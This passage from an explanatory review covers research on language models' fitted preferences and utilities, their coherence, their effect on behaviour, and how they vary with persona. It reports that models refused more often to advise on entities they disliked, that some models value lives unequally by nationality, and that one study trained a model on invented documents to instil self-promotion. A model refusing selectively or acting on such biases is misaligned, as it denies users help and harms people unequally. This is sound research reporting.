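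Chawla and colleagues tested the models' choices for strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that the customer choosing delivery slots violated by one choice. The models violated it far more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the options fixed. The researchers concluded that no single ranking with the same kind of random error for every option could explain the choices.

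This conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to Mazeika and colleagues' fits, which let the variance differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, with standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. B then beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, although A is slightly better than B on average. This violates strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B's choices, however, did form a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Fixed average utilities can't produce that pattern, even with unequal variances.

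Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several rankings, which assumes that the language model picks one at random before each choice. Even if every ranking is transitive, cycles can appear when the choices are added up, as can happen when three voters rank the options differently. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. It did best on the runaway car and the isotopes.

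Finding several rankings in a model doesn't necessarily mean that it has several sets of values. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population among 50 American cities, but another put it forty-first, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated errors across comparisons could produce the same results as a mixture, and that nobody has independently checked whether the fitted rankings correspond to anything in the models.

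Larger commercial models may vary less. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and grouped the answers by the position they took. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 positions per question and took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of questions. But a model can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across questions, as GPT-5.4 did in Ajayi and colleagues' test.

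### Do the preferences affect behaviour?

People often work harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models do too. The study first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including saving the lives of people of different nationalities and religions. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

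The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The instructions described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome near the top of its ranking and another for an outcome near the bottom. Three other language models compared the two versions without knowing which was which. The table shows the results of this experiment and of three control experiments.

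| First version | Second version | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for special effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there could be a small effect, but not one close to that of asking for more effort. The controls show that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognize it. The last row also shows that the models could respond to the cause, although they may have done worse because their training discourages them from helping with anything harmful.

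These results count against treating a fitted utility as an incentive, but they don't show that the preferences aren't real. A conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another would translate equally well for both. If training has taught a model to do every task properly, its preferences might affect only the decisions it treats as its own.

A language model's preferences can predict the advice it gives. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ranked five models' preferences among 72 entities and then, in separate conversations, asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The preference and donation rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models advised on dividing $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities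 they liked less.

Choosing where to donate is close to stating a preference, so high correlations there are unsurprising. Slama and colleagues found a weaker link when the models answered reading questions to win money for an entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect on more complicated agentic tasks.

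Wang and colleagues had each model choose one of two tasks and then do it. The models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. By the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Coherence rose with capability, unlike in Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, but Wang and colleagues measured it by counting cycles, which can miss reversals when one feature changes slightly.

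*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether costs or rewards would lead models to give up a preferred theme. Claude Opus 4's preference for one theme fell from 42% to 36% when the experimenters added costs, and to 33% when they added rewards. This suggests that the model weighs its preference against other things, though the costs and rewards depended on several kinds of behaviour at once.

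The preferences a model expresses in answers to questions can also differ from those it acts on in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers suggested more concern for others and the environment than they showed in three social dilemmas, where they favoured their own payoff. Preferences inferred from one game, together with how reliably a model acted on them, helped predict its choices in another. An engineer predicting how an agent will negotiate should therefore start from its behaviour in similar negotiations.

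### Values, answers or personas?

A fitted utility could describe a value system that guides a model in many settings. It could also only summarize the model's answers to one kind of question, or average the different preferences of several personas (characters the model can adopt). The table shows what we would expect to find in each case.

| Test | One value system | Summary of answers | Several personas |
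|---|---|---|---|
| Change the type of question | Similar ranking | Ranking may change | Similar ranking if the persona stays the same |
| Let the model act on its choice | Actions fit the ranking | No reliable link | Actions fit the current persona's ranking |
| Give the model another role | Some of the ranking persists | No clear expectation | Ranking changes with the role |
| Ask several questions in one conversation | As consistent as in separate conversations | No special consistency | More consistent than in separate conversations |

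A model's internal activity provides another kind of evidence. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's internal activity while it processes the task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

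Gilg and colleagues also used the probe to change Gemma's choices. They pushed the internal activity for one task in the direction that the probe associates with high utility, and the activity for the other task in the opposite direction. Gemma then chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the push, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A mentalist about preferences would find this more persuasive than a good fit, because it identifies something inside the model that affects its choices. But these were choices between tasks, so the result doesn't confirm that GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives have a similar basis.

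The preferences depended on the persona. When the researchers instructed a model to be evil, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with those of its usual assistant persona. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities (correlation 0.24), and steering the model along the probe's direction changed the choices of every persona tested. The personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanisms for evaluating tasks but favour different tasks. Gilg and colleagues found no clear evidence of a single set of preferences behind all the personas.

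Further training can weaken a model's preferences too. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained Qwen3 14B on invented documents meant to give it a particular habit, such as promoting itself. They measured how far its fitted choice probabilities were from 50%, on a scale from 0 (always 50%) to 100 (always certain). The average fell from 65.3 to 33.4, meaning the probability of the model choosing its favoured option in a typical pair fell from about 83% to 67%. Utilities fitted to one version of a model may therefore predict the next version's choices poorly.

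The current evidence fits a mixture of these accounts better than any one of them. Preferences that predict a model's advice and choice of tasks are more than a summary of its answers to one questionnaire. But the reversals in Ajayi and colleagues' curves, and the shifts in preferences when the role or type of question changes, are hard to reconcile with one stable value system.

Asking several questions in one conversation could help to distinguish a model that adopts different personas from one that is indifferent. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes A, B, C in half of its conversations and C, B, A in the other half. If researchers ask one question per conversation, the model will choose each option in a pair half the time, and three equal utilities will fit the data perfectly. If they ask two, the model will choose B over C whenever it has chosen A over B. An indifferent model's answers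 would show no such connection, unless it was trying to stay consistent with its first answer. To reduce that risk, researchers could first ask about an unrelated subject on which the personas are known to differ.

Researchers could test the exchange rates between lives by giving a model a job that requires the trade-off without mentioning it. For example, the model could decide the order in which to deliver urgent medicines, using patient records that are identical except for nationality. If the ten-to-one rate guides its decisions, it should tend to put Japanese patients before American ones. If nationality makes no difference, the rate describes the model's answers to direct questions but not how it does this job. Repeating the test with the model in several roles would show whether any bias is general or limited to some of its personas.
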